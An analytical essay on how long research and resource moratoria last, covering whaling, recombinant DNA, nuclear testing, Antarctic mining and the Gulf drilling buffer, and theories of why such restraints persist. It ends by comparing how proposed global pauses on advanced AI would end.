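| Mixed | Whaling; radioactive dumping; cloning; Antarctic mining; GM crops in Europe | The GM halt ended after five years; the other four restraints continue |

### The US–Mexico drilling buffer

The drilling buffer is one of the few moratoria that ended much as its adopters intended. A 1978 treaty divided most of the Gulf of Mexico between the United States and Mexico but left out a triangle of 4.5 million acres in the deep centre, known as the Western Gap. People believed it held a lot of oil and gas, and by the 1990s American companies wanted to drill there. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, lacked the technology to do so, and Mexican law barred it from taking foreign partners. Mexico feared a "straw effect", in which American wells would drain shared reservoirs from their side of the line.

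In 1997 the United States announced that it would not lease any of the area until the two countries reached an agreement. Their 2000 treaty drew a boundary and banned drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of it on either side for ten years. They later extended the ban to 2014. In 2012 they signed a second treaty, on jointly developing shared reservoirs. Once it took effect, the moratorium ended and the United States began issuing leases near the boundary.

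The conditions were unusually good because only two governments had to agree, both wanted the oil, and the United States gave up little except time. Herzog and Parson think the delay also let Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, build support at home for partnerships with foreign companies. They mention no campaign like the one in Antarctica to keep the area closed for good. Even so, the two countries needed more than the ten years they had allowed.

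### Whether type predicts length

At first sight, a moratorium's type seems to make a large difference to how long it lasts. Both of the pure risk-management pauses ended within about a year. The four restraints that include objections of principle (whaling, dumping, cloning and Antarctic mining) have all lasted for decades. Bargaining moratoria vary so much in length that the type is almost no help in predicting how long one will last.

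However, a moratorium's type is hard to separate from who adopted it. Scientists who wanted to get back to work adopted both of the short pauses, while governments adopted the long ones. Herzog and Parson expect this, because they think people who practise an activity will never support a principled-conflict moratorium on it. The American funding pause on virus research helps a little to separate the two explanations, though it is only one case. A government imposed it to manage a risk, and it ended after three years, which is much closer to the length of the scientists' pauses than to that of the whaling moratorium.

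Herzog and Parson's reasoning may also be circular, because they sorted the moratoria after seeing how they had turned out. Several supporters of the whaling moratorium presented it as temporary in 1982, and it now looks like a conflict of principle partly because it outlasted the scientists' work on safe catches. A type assigned partly because a moratorium survived cannot explain why it survived. A fair test would sort moratoria using only documents from the time they were adopted.

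Herzog and Parson's advice on what each type needs to work is more useful. A risk-management moratorium must allow research to assess the risk, and outsiders must trust the assessment. The DNA biologists largely met both conditions, but the influenza researchers did not meet the second. A bargaining moratorium must cover any act that would wreck the talks and be even-handed enough for everyone to comply.

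In a conflict of principle, any benefits of a moratorium tend to be indirect. For example, vandals had been attacking GM field trials in Europe, and Herzog and Parson credit the halt to GM approvals with a later fall in violence. In the American dispute over fetal research, time helped because scientists developed sources of stem cells that did not require embryos.

Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2011), in *Moratoria in international politics*, compared only the GM halt and the whaling moratorium. Both formally postponed a decision until scientists had done more research. They argue that in practice the GM halt reduced political tension when the European Union was under pressure from its members over the environment and from the United States over trade, while the whaling moratorium was a moral condemnation of killing whales.

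The distinction between political disputes and moral condemnation fits the later history of the GM and whaling moratoria, since moral condemnation has no natural end, while political disputes can cool down. But the voting rules could also explain why the GM moratorium ended and the whaling moratorium did not. Lifting the whaling moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, whereas GM approvals could resume once the European Commission was willing to act without agreement among ministers.

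### Pauses that became bans by neglect

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the American cloning commission, Cook-Deegan writes that some moratoria are genuine pauses, but others are "a ban I don't want to call a ban". American restrictions on research with human fetuses and embryos have included both kinds.

In 1974 Congress halted most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a national commission had made recommendations. After it made them, the government adopted rules in 1975 that let most of the research resume. Riskier studies and all studies of in vitro fertilisation needed approval from a federal ethics board. The government then gave the board's budget to a new presidential commission, and the board closed in 1980. Its approval was still compulsory, so the government could no longer fund these studies, although nobody had voted for a ban.

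Something similar happened after a 1985 law imposed another moratorium and created a committee to advise Congress. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report, and the restriction stayed until 1993. In both cases, lifting the moratorium depended on a body that the government then let lapse. Anyone who makes a moratorium depend on a report or an approval therefore also needs to secure funding for the body that provides it.

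Since 1996 Congress has used the annual health budget to forbid federal funding of research that destroys embryos. The ban formally lasts one year, but Herzog and Parson found that Congress had renewed it every year up to the time they wrote. The WTO's moratoria needed a fresh consensus for each renewal, while this ban is renewed as part of a budget that Congress has to pass anyway. An expiry date is much less likely to end a restraint when renewal is part of a larger bill that legislators want to pass.

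Cook-Deegan also compares different ways of restricting heritable changes to human DNA. An American advisory committee said only that it would not consider such proposals for the time being, so it could change its mind after giving public notice. Germany made the work a crime, and only its parliament could lift the ban. In 1995 researchers proposed preventing mitochondrial diseases by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. Mitochondria are small structures in cells that have their own genes, and children inherit them from their mothers. Earlier debates about heritable changes had not anticipated this technique, but the German law very likely forbade it.

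He suggests case-by-case review instead of precise legal definitions. Later events only partly support him. Britain's parliament changed the law in 2015 to allow mitochondrial treatment, so a statute can be flexible when legislators want it to be. That year, the US Congress used a budget bill to stop regulators from considering applications, which made the committee's flexible wording irrelevant.

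His paper also says that he knew of no violations of the voluntary DNA pause, but of two violations of the guidelines that replaced it. One was Martin Cline's experiment on patients abroad. The other took place in San Francisco in early 1977, when two researchers copied the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone using a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. One of them destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was less safe than the first.

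Cook-Deegan believes there would have been more violations if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. He thinks scientists will hold back for a while but resist a permanent limit on work they consider valuable. This is plausible, but two known violations are not much evidence, and the guidelines were in force far longer than the pause, so scientists had more time to break them.

### A count of twelve restraints

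The table below follows Herzog and Parson's cases, except that it counts nuclear testing twice, because the two sets of pauses had different outcomes, and leaves out fetal research, which has stopped and restarted too often for its moratorium to have a single length. Restraints that changed form, such as the dumping pause that became a ban, count as continuing if the activity has stayed off limits.

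| Restraint | Counted from | Ended | Length by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1974 | 1975 | 7 months |
| Scientists' influenza pause | 2012 | 2013 | 1 year |
| Three-power test moratorium | 1958 | 1961 | Nearly 3 years |
| European halt to GM approvals | 1999 | 2004 | Nearly 5 years |
| US–Mexico drilling buffer | 2001, when the treaty took effect | 2014 | 13 years |
| Intellectual-property complaints | 1995 | 2026 | 31 years |
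| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | Continuing | 29 years |
| Nuclear tests, present pauses | 1992 | Continuing | 34 years |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | Continuing | 40 years |
| Radioactive dumping | 1983 | Continuing | 43 years |
| Antarctic mining | 1977 | Continuing | 49 years |
| Antarctic claims | 1961, when the treaty took effect | Continuing | 65 years |

Six of the twelve moratoria are still in force. The moratorium on intellectual-property complaints lapsed in March 2026, after 31 years. The five that ended before it had each lasted about 13 years or less, but its lapse shows that a moratorium can still end after surviving for fifteen years or so.

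The six restraints that ended lasted nine years on average. That is not the typical length of a moratorium, because the average leaves out most of the longest-lived ones, which have not ended. The whaling moratorium, for example, will last at least 40 years, but nobody knows when it will end. Statisticians call such cases censored and count each one only for the years observed so far.

The twelve restraints have been in force for about 313 years in total, with six endings, or one for every 52 years. Four of the endings came within a restraint's first five years. Those early periods total about 49 years, so there was one ending for every 12 years. The other two endings came in the remaining years, which total about 264, or one for every 132 years.

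The standard way to estimate the share of restraints that last beyond a given age is to take each age up to then at which a restraint ended, find the proportion that lasted beyond it, and multiply these proportions together. Seven of the twelve lasted more than 13 years. Six of those had reached age 31 by 2026, and one of the six ended at that age, so the estimated share lasting more than 31 years is 7/12 × 5/6, or about 49 per cent. With so few cases, one more lapse would change this figure considerably.

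The falling rate doesn't prove that moratoria become more durable as they age, because weak ones drop out early and leave behind those that were strong from the start. If four of the twelve had been fragile from the beginning and the rest durable, the figures would look much the same.

The count also depends on how one treats the doubtful cases:

- The dumping pause became a ban in 1993, and the voluntary pause on Antarctic mining gave way to a binding ban that took effect in 1998. If a moratorium ends when a ban replaces it, only four of the twelve are still in force.
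- The South Centre argues that intellectual-property complaints are still unavailable, and several European countries went on blocking the growing of GM crops after approvals resumed. Counting both as continuing, and leaving the rest as in the table, gives eight of twelve.
- Most restraints on cloning are bans that nobody called temporary, and the freeze on Antarctic claims lasts as long as the treaty does. Without these two, four of the remaining ten survive.
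- The moratorium on intellectual-property complaints had a gap of almost two years around 2000. If it was really two moratoria, one lasted five years and the other about 24, and six of thirteen survive.

Between a third and two thirds of the restraints are still in force, depending on these choices. Each choice is defensible, so the record does not support a precise survival rate.

### Missing cases

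Herzog and Parson left out moratoria that were only proposed, so the count above has a selection bias and can't be used to estimate a proposal's chances of adoption. They list eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering alone, and none had produced a binding halt to any method of reflecting sunlight when they wrote.

Forgotten short pauses are missing too. A laboratory that stops an experiment for a month, or a ministry that suspends a type of licence for a season, usually leaves little for scholars to write about. A long moratorium has more time to attract attention. A list of the moratoria in force on a random day would also be about a hundred times as likely to include a given sixty-year moratorium as a given seven-month one.

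Famous cases therefore probably make moratoria look more durable than they are. Some bias may run in the other direction, because a restraint that everyone accepts can last for decades without debate. Measuring lifespans properly would require finding every moratorium adopted in a given period, including obscure ones, and following each until it ended.

### Larger samples of treaties

Random samples of treaties avoid some of this bias. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos examined 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. The typical agreement has a finite duration. About 70 per cent allow a party to withdraw, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation for a time without leaving.

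Her article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tests an explanation for these end dates. States may refuse to commit to an agreement if they expect circumstances could change what they gain from it, and a finite term limits how long they would have to live with a bad bargain. The theory predicts that finite terms are more common when uncertainty is high and governments dislike risk, and less common when renegotiating is difficult. Data from a random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions.

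Only four of the twelve restraints clearly began with an end date, although this theory suggests that moratoria on poorly understood technologies are good candidates for one. The four were the influenza pause, the American test pledge of 1958, the drilling buffer and the moratorium on intellectual-property complaints. All four outlasted their first term and have since ended, while only two of the other eight have ended.

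The evidence that end dates make restraints shorter may be weaker than it looks, because a short term may reflect an existing dispute, as at the WTO, or an expectation of finishing soon, as in the Gulf of Mexico. The classification is also uncertain, since some of the cloning restraints, such as Israel's, have fixed terms.

An agreement's expiry doesn't necessarily mean that cooperation has failed. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko measured how long American agreements lasted by checking when they disappeared from the State Department's annual list. Koremenos objected that the parties may never have wanted some of them to last, and that states often follow one time-limited agreement with another. Nyarko's method would count the drilling buffer as an agreement that didn't last, although the two governments ended it because they had a better arrangement.

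### Withdrawal and the death of organisations

Withdrawal clauses are much more common than withdrawals. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the international lawyer Laurence Helfer counted about 1,550 withdrawals from roughly 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. That is less than one withdrawal for every three treaties, even though most of these treaties had several members that could have left. Some members left only to replace an old treaty with a newer version.

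A count of withdrawals doesn't show how often treaties collapse, because the other parties usually stay. The whaling moratorium, for example, continued after Japan left the International Whaling Commission. Such a count also leaves out states that get what they want by threatening to leave, which Helfer considers an important use of exit clauses.

In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced about 560 international organisations that governments had founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed by 2015. In later work she found that new organisations and those with few members were especially vulnerable, often to outside shocks such as wars.

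Her finding that new organisations face a higher risk is similar to the early endings among the twelve moratoria, and her sample is far larger. But organisations have staff and budgets to defend, which a moratorium may lack. An organisation oversees the moratorium on whaling, but the national pauses on nuclear testing would continue even if the test ban organisation closed.

An institution can also formally survive without doing much of what it was set up to do. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray, another political scientist, classified international economic organisations by whether they were still operating and making progress towards their goals. About half were alive, a tenth were dead, and nearly 40 per cent were "zombies" that still operated but achieved much less than their founders had intended.

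Her distinction is useful for moratoria if it is clear what each one was supposed to do. Whaling countries openly hunt outside the moratorium, but they catch far fewer whales than in the 1960s, so it is hard to call that moratorium a zombie. The moratorium on intellectual-property complaints fits the label better, because WTO members kept renewing it without settling the dispute it had postponed.

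## Theories of why restraints outlast or fail their purpose

The count of twelve suggests that restraints that survive their first few years often last for decades, but it doesn't show why. The best-developed explanations come from research on constitutions, trade reform and medical ethics. Each explains some moratoria but not others.

### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) uses "veto player" for any person or group whose agreement is necessary for a decision, such as a president, a coalition party or a chamber of parliament. He argues that a policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members of each group agree more closely among themselves.

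He measures the room for change by the number of alternatives that could defeat the present policy. For example, suppose the catch limit for whales is zero, two governments must agree to change it, and each prefers whatever limit is closest to its own ideal. The first wants 100 whales, so it would accept any limit below 200. The second wants 1,000 and would accept any limit below 2,000, so they can agree on anything below 200. If the first government's ideal were zero, they couldn't agree on any hunt, even if the second cut its demand to ten whales.

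The theory fits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which gives 44 states with very different interests a veto over its entry into force. It fits the Antarctic mining ban less well. Any of the 26 consultative parties could have blocked the ban in 1991, yet they adopted it just three years after agreeing to allow mining. The parties' preferences had changed while the voting rule stayed the same, and the theory doesn't predict when preferences will change.

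Scholars disagree about how much constitutional amendment rules matter. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured this culture by rates of amendment, which may partly reflect how easy the rules were. Tsebelis rejects the cultural explanation in *Changing the Rules* (2025), but he accepts in his chapter *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* that amendments are more frequent and more significant when preferences are close together.

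A restraint can also last when the voting rule makes it easy to lift. Britain's ban on reproductive cloning has lasted because hardly anyone wants to repeal it. Tsebelis counts Britain as having a single veto player, the governing party, so a British government could repeal the ban quite easily.

### Two worked examples

If members must renew a restraint every two years and succeed 90 per cent of the time, it lasts ten terms on average, or 20 years. If it instead continues until somebody repeals it, and the chance of repeal is 2 per cent each year, it lasts 50 years on average.

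A few very long-lasting restraints raise both averages. Half of the renewable restraints would end within 14 years, and half of the others within about 35. Only 7 per cent of the renewable ones would last more than 50 years, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

A 90 per cent chance of renewal is realistic in at least one case. WTO members renewed their moratorium on digital duties eleven times and failed to renew it once or twice, depending on how the gap after 1999 is counted, which is a success rate of 85 to 92 per cent. The length of each term matters as much as the chance of renewal. With ten-year terms and a 90 per cent chance, a moratorium would last 100 years on average.

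The second example concerns agreements that need everyone's consent. Suppose each government consents with a probability of 90 per cent, whatever the others do.

| Governments that must consent | Chance that all do | Consent rate each would need for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 87% |
| 26 | 6% | 97% |
| 44 | 1% | 98% |

If all 44 governments must agree, a ban will probably never take effect, or never be repealed once in force, even if each government has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. If only three-quarters had to agree, the same odds would produce the required 33 governments more than 99 per cent of the time.

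The example assumes that governments decide independently, but they belong to alliances, respond to the same events and wait for their rivals. Pakistan, for instance, is unlikely to join the test ban before India does. If all 44 governments always decided alike, the chance of unanimous consent would be 90 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the real figure could fall anywhere in between. All 26 Antarctic parties ratified the mining ban within seven years, which would be surprising if each had decided independently with a 90 per cent chance of ratifying.

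Assuming that governments decide independently can also overstate the chance of agreement. When every government has a veto, each can hold out for a concession, so requiring unanimity may itself make each less likely to consent. And if one government will never agree, the chance of agreement is zero, even if the average probability of consent is 90 per cent.

### Status quo bias

People may keep a restraint simply because it is already there. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with cheaper but much less reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Sixty per cent of the group with reliable service and 58 per cent of the other group chose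 what they already had, while 6 per cent of each group chose the other group's service.

Their reversal test checks for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity should explain why the present level is better than those on either side, since this is not true of most possible levels.

The reversal test works well for the 14-day limit on growing human embryos. Someone who opposes extending the limit to 28 days but wouldn't shorten it to seven needs to explain why 14 is right. They can answer that the embryo's body begins to take shape at about that time, though others may not find this convincing. The test is less useful for whaling or Antarctic mining, where the permitted amount is already zero, so it can't be lowered.

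Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping an imperfect status quo can be reasonable. The burden of changing it may outweigh the benefits, as might happen if the United States went metric, or the change may risk losses much larger than its possible gains. A government that opposes lifting a moratorium could use either argument, for example by citing the cost of building an inspection system.

If status quo bias were strong, restraints would survive even when the participants would not adopt them today. Most countries' continued use of the 14-day limit is consistent with this, but the recombinant DNA pause is not, because the scientists who adopted it ended it within seven months. The experiments also tested individuals, and a government delegation with instructions and expert advisers may be less prone to the bias.

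### Uncertainty about who would gain

Rational voters can reject a change that most of them would later have liked. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) gives an example, scaled up here to 100 people. A reform would give 60 people $30 each and cost the other 40 people $30 each. Forty of the winners know they will win, because they work in an industry that will grow. The other 20 winners work in a shrinking industry alongside the 40 losers, and nobody there knows who will win or lose. If all 60 people in that industry have the same odds, each expects to lose $10 on average, so they vote against the reform and defeat it 60 to 40.

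Each of those 60 workers therefore has a one-in-three chance of gaining $30 and a two-in-three chance of losing $30, an expected loss of $10. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails 60 to 40. If they had known in advance whether they would gain or lose, it would have passed 60 to 40.

Uncertainty can also lead people to adopt a reform that most of them regret, but they can vote to reverse it once they know how it affects them. When they reject a reform, they learn nothing new about its effects, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik use this difference to explain why business groups in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed free-trade reforms, but became their firmest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed them.

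Lifting a moratorium is a reform of this kind, so the model predicts that a moratorium will last longer when the people who would benefit from lifting it don't know that they would. Antarctic mining partly fits, because no country knows whether it would ever have a profitable mine there. But the same uncertainty didn't stop the consultative parties from adopting rules for mining in 1988. Whaling doesn't fit, since Norway, Iceland and Japan know that their whalers would benefit.

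### The missing lobby

A restraint can also last because the people who would have campaigned against it no longer have a reason to. Companies sell their ships or machines, workers find other jobs, and customers get used to substitutes. Some may come to prefer the new arrangement. Ciccone (2004), in a comment on *Resistance to Reform*, argues similarly that people move into the activities a trade reform favours and then vote to keep the reform.

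Brazil voted against the whaling moratorium in 1982, when it still had whalers, and later became a leading sponsor of the proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary. The theory predicts this change, but Brazil also became a democracy during those years, and its politics changed in many other ways. Japan doesn't fit the theory, because its government campaigned to lift the moratorium for about three decades, even though whaling was by then a tiny part of its economy.

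Governments can also keep an industry alive on purpose. The United States kept funding its weapons laboratories after it stopped nuclear testing. Their scientists could help resume testing if a president ordered it, which makes that moratorium easier to reverse than one that closes an industry.

### Restraints that block research

Some moratoria are meant to last until an activity is shown to be safe, but they forbid the research that could show it. According to Herzog and Parson, a broad moratorium may stop valuable research, while a narrow one may miss new techniques and gradually become symbolic while still requiring a lot of paperwork.

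Missing evidence is most likely to prolong a restraint when it can only come from the forbidden activity. The early recombinant DNA rules had this problem because they limited the experiments that could have shown which precautions were unnecessary. The whaling moratorium is different, since scientists worked out their formula for setting catch limits while commercial hunting was still suspended.

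### When waiting is worthwhile

A long moratorium may still be the right choice. If people expect to learn more about an irreversible action, postponing it keeps their options open, a benefit economists call option value.

Suppose an activity has an 80 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm worth 300. Acting now has an expected value of 80 − 60, or 20. If research will reveal whether the activity is harmful, people can wait and go ahead only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 80. Waiting is therefore better if the delay reduces that value by less than 60. If each year of delay reduces it by 10, the research has to finish in less than six years.

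The example also shows a gap in one of Bostrom and Ord's arguments. They say uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harms exceed the expected benefits. Here the expected benefits of acting now are greater, but waiting for the research is still better because the harm would be permanent.

Waiting has much less value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A moratorium that blocks the necessary research leaves people facing the same gamble later, after losing 10 for every year of delay. Waiting is also less valuable when the action is easy to reverse, because people can try it and stop if it goes badly.

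Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Herzog and Parson write that some methods of reflecting sunlight could cool the Earth within about a year, but could not reverse slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets. If a moratorium on these methods lasted until the ice sheets were lost, lifting it would not restore them. But opponents fear that reckless use could do more harm than anything scientists project from climate change. When both acting and waiting could cause permanent damage, option value alone can't determine whether to keep a moratorium.

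### Why restraints fail early

Game theory can explain simply why a government might break a restraint it would like everyone to keep. Suppose a government would gain 10 this year by breaking the restraint but lose 2 in every later year because others would break it too. The government gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, partly because the restraint might collapse anyway. The later losses then add up to 18, more than the gain of 10, so the government does better by complying. Each row of the table changes one assumption, and each change makes breaking the restraint the better choice.

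| What changes | Gain | Later losses | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government expects the restraint to fail sooner, so the weight falls to 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Soviet nuclear tests in 1961, after talks had stalled | The recombinant DNA pause, which had no known breaches although the first to break it might have gained a scientific lead |
| The activity becomes twice as valuable | 20 | 18 | The 14-day embryo rule, which a scientific society relaxed after laboratories neared the limit | The present nuclear test pauses, which have held while China builds up its arsenal |
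| Outsiders already cause half of the damage | 10 | 9 | The French test of 1960, which gave Soviet officials a grievance | North Korea's tests, after which the major powers still did not test |
| Others take three years to notice | 27 | 15 | Soviet whalers, who hid illegal catches for decades | Human cloning, which a private clinic might hide but nobody is known to have achieved |

The temptation in the first row can be self-reinforcing. If governments start to doubt that a restraint will last, each has less to lose by breaking it, which gives the others more reason to doubt. A firm end date could have the same effect as it approaches, because others will soon be free to resume whether or not anyone cheats.

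The evidence on detection is biased because undiscovered breaches don't appear in the record. Some restraints that seem to have survived poor monitoring may have failed in secret.

The model also leaves out reputation, public opinion and the possibility that officials think the activity is wrong. Any of these could make a government comply when the model predicts cheating. The model can't explain why North Korea tested openly, knowing that other countries would detect the explosions and punish it.

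### Leaving, and what happens if nobody can

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organisation can either leave ("exit") or stay and press for change ("voice"). Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to leave. Nigeria's railways, for example, stayed bad partly because their unhappiest customers switched to lorries instead of campaigning for better trains.

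When a member leaves a moratorium, it can also last longer for those who remain. Suppose lifting a restraint takes at least three quarters of the votes, and 60 of 80 members want to lift it. If one of the 60 leaves, only 59 of the remaining 79 want to lift it, which is just under three quarters. When a determined campaigner leaves, as Japan left the whaling commission, the loss of its campaigning may matter more than the loss of its vote.

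But a country's exit also helps the case for repeal, because the activity continues there. Crews keep their skills, companies keep their customers, and other countries can see the results without lifting the restraint themselves. Seeing the results could solve the problem in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, in which people who reject a change never learn how it would have affected them. The results may also convince those countries that the restraint was right.

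Evidence from other countries doesn't always persuade governments to lift a restraint. Herzog and Parson report that genetically modified varieties made up most US planting of several major crops, and that multiple scientific reviews had found their risks similar to those of conventional crops. Several European governments still refused to let farmers grow them.

If no party could leave, fewer governments would probably join. The United States insisted on a way out before it accepted the Antarctic mining ban, and most of the treaties in Koremenos's sample allow withdrawal. Members that wanted to escape the restraint would have to press for its repeal, perhaps by obstructing other business until they got it. With enough votes, they might end the restraint sooner than if the most dissatisfied members had been free to leave.

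If a blocking minority could always prevent a moratorium from being lifted, members who wanted to resume the activity could do so only by breaking the rules, and each breach would give others a reason to follow. If nobody broke the rules, the industry and its skills could disappear everywhere, leaving no country to show how the activity worked in practice. The moratorium could then last indefinitely, even if most members would have gladly lifted it after seeing the results.

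## How proposed global AI limits would end

The best-known early proposal for a pause in AI development is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims for twenty years without superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence, reproduced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, released a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

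Two more proposals came from inside the industry in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would be bound | When it would end | Who would decide | How a party could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
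| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | After at least six months | Nobody named | By resuming, since the pause was voluntary |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Development of superintelligence | Countries, at first through their own laws | Twenty years is the target | National governments, later an international system | By repealing its own laws, at least at first |
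| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named | Not stated |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Large-scale training and dangerous AI research | A coalition led by the United States and China | When development can proceed without catastrophic risks | Member governments | By withdrawing from the agreement |
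| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow down | Nobody yet | None | Nobody named | No restraint to leave |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities would improve more slowly | Anthropic at first, then other companies and countries | No date; companies take "adequate time" for safety | Companies and governments, with outside evaluators checking | By dropping a voluntary commitment, until a law requires it |

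### Six months and twenty years

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months" and to spend the time writing shared safety rules with independent experts. It didn't explain what should happen if the rules were unfinished after six months, or how to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4.

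More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but the major companies kept developing AI and the pause never began. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop. When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

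Amodei argues in his 2026 essay that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling models that can. He thinks an extra year or two would be much more useful now. His point about research is reasonable, but the 2023 letter calling for a pause also wanted time to write rules and set up independent audits, which didn't require more capable models.

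*A Narrow Path* first calls for national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, which is a goal rather than an expiry date. Countries would then create an international oversight system, and scientists would work on measuring intelligence and designing AI that stays under human control. Unless legislators set an end date, the laws would remain in force after the twenty years, whether or not the science had succeeded.

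### Conditions that name no judge

The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. It doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or what percentage of them would have to. A survey of researchers at AI companies might give a different answer from a survey of their critics.

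Public support is easier to measure, but the statement doesn't specify whose support counts. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that the institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). Neither poll shows how much support would be enough to lift a prohibition, or whether pollsters would also have to ask people in China.

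Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition, because the statement says only that nobody should lift it sooner. Similarly, the whaling moratorium required members to consider new catch limits but not to adopt any.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting the scale of AI training, along with dangerous research, until development can proceed without the risks they describe, which include human extinction, misuse and geopolitical instability. This goal is clear, but it would make a poor condition for ending the restrictions. A government that wanted to keep them could always point to some remaining risk, and geopolitical instability might continue even if scientists had solved every technical problem.

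MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on AI governance describes a short pause that would give governments time to prepare a stable, long-term moratorium. During the moratorium, researchers would learn enough about AI systems to solve the safety problems with confidence, while narrow AI for biology or medicine continued. A related document, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offers its text as an illustration. Its writers describe themselves as "not policymakers" with little knowledge of international law, and presumably expect negotiators to replace much of the wording.

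A treaty proposal from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would limit the computing power that developers may use for advanced AI. The limit would last until "experts and policymakers are confident" that such systems are safe. The proposal doesn't specify which experts would decide, or what happens if they are confident and the policymakers are not.

The same proposal borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had more precise terms for its own ending. That treaty took effect in 1970 and required its parties to meet after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could use a similar rule and create an organisation to work out, during the fixed period, when development could safely resume. The drafters would still have to decide what happens if the organisation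 cannot agree, or if it loses its government funding, as the American ethics board on fetal research did.

### Slowing down without a halt

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" sets no condition for ending a pause because it would not impose one. Its signatories want the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and they want the effort to be international (CNN report carried by 6abc, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which does not commit them to slow down on a particular date.

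Fist, Khan and colleagues' reply to the letter, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explains what would have to come first. Governments should specify thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If a company crossed one, governments should give it reasons to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues also want better technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

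Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian countries. The evaluators would check whether companies kept their commitments, but the essay sets no score or date at which companies could speed up again.

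He became more specific on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, but it would have to act to do so. Otherwise, each model's waiting period would end automatically, even if the law behind it lasted for decades.

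Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimates the rule's effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, his model predicts it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its experimental 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain, but they suggest that a restraint can expire on schedule partly because it requires so little.

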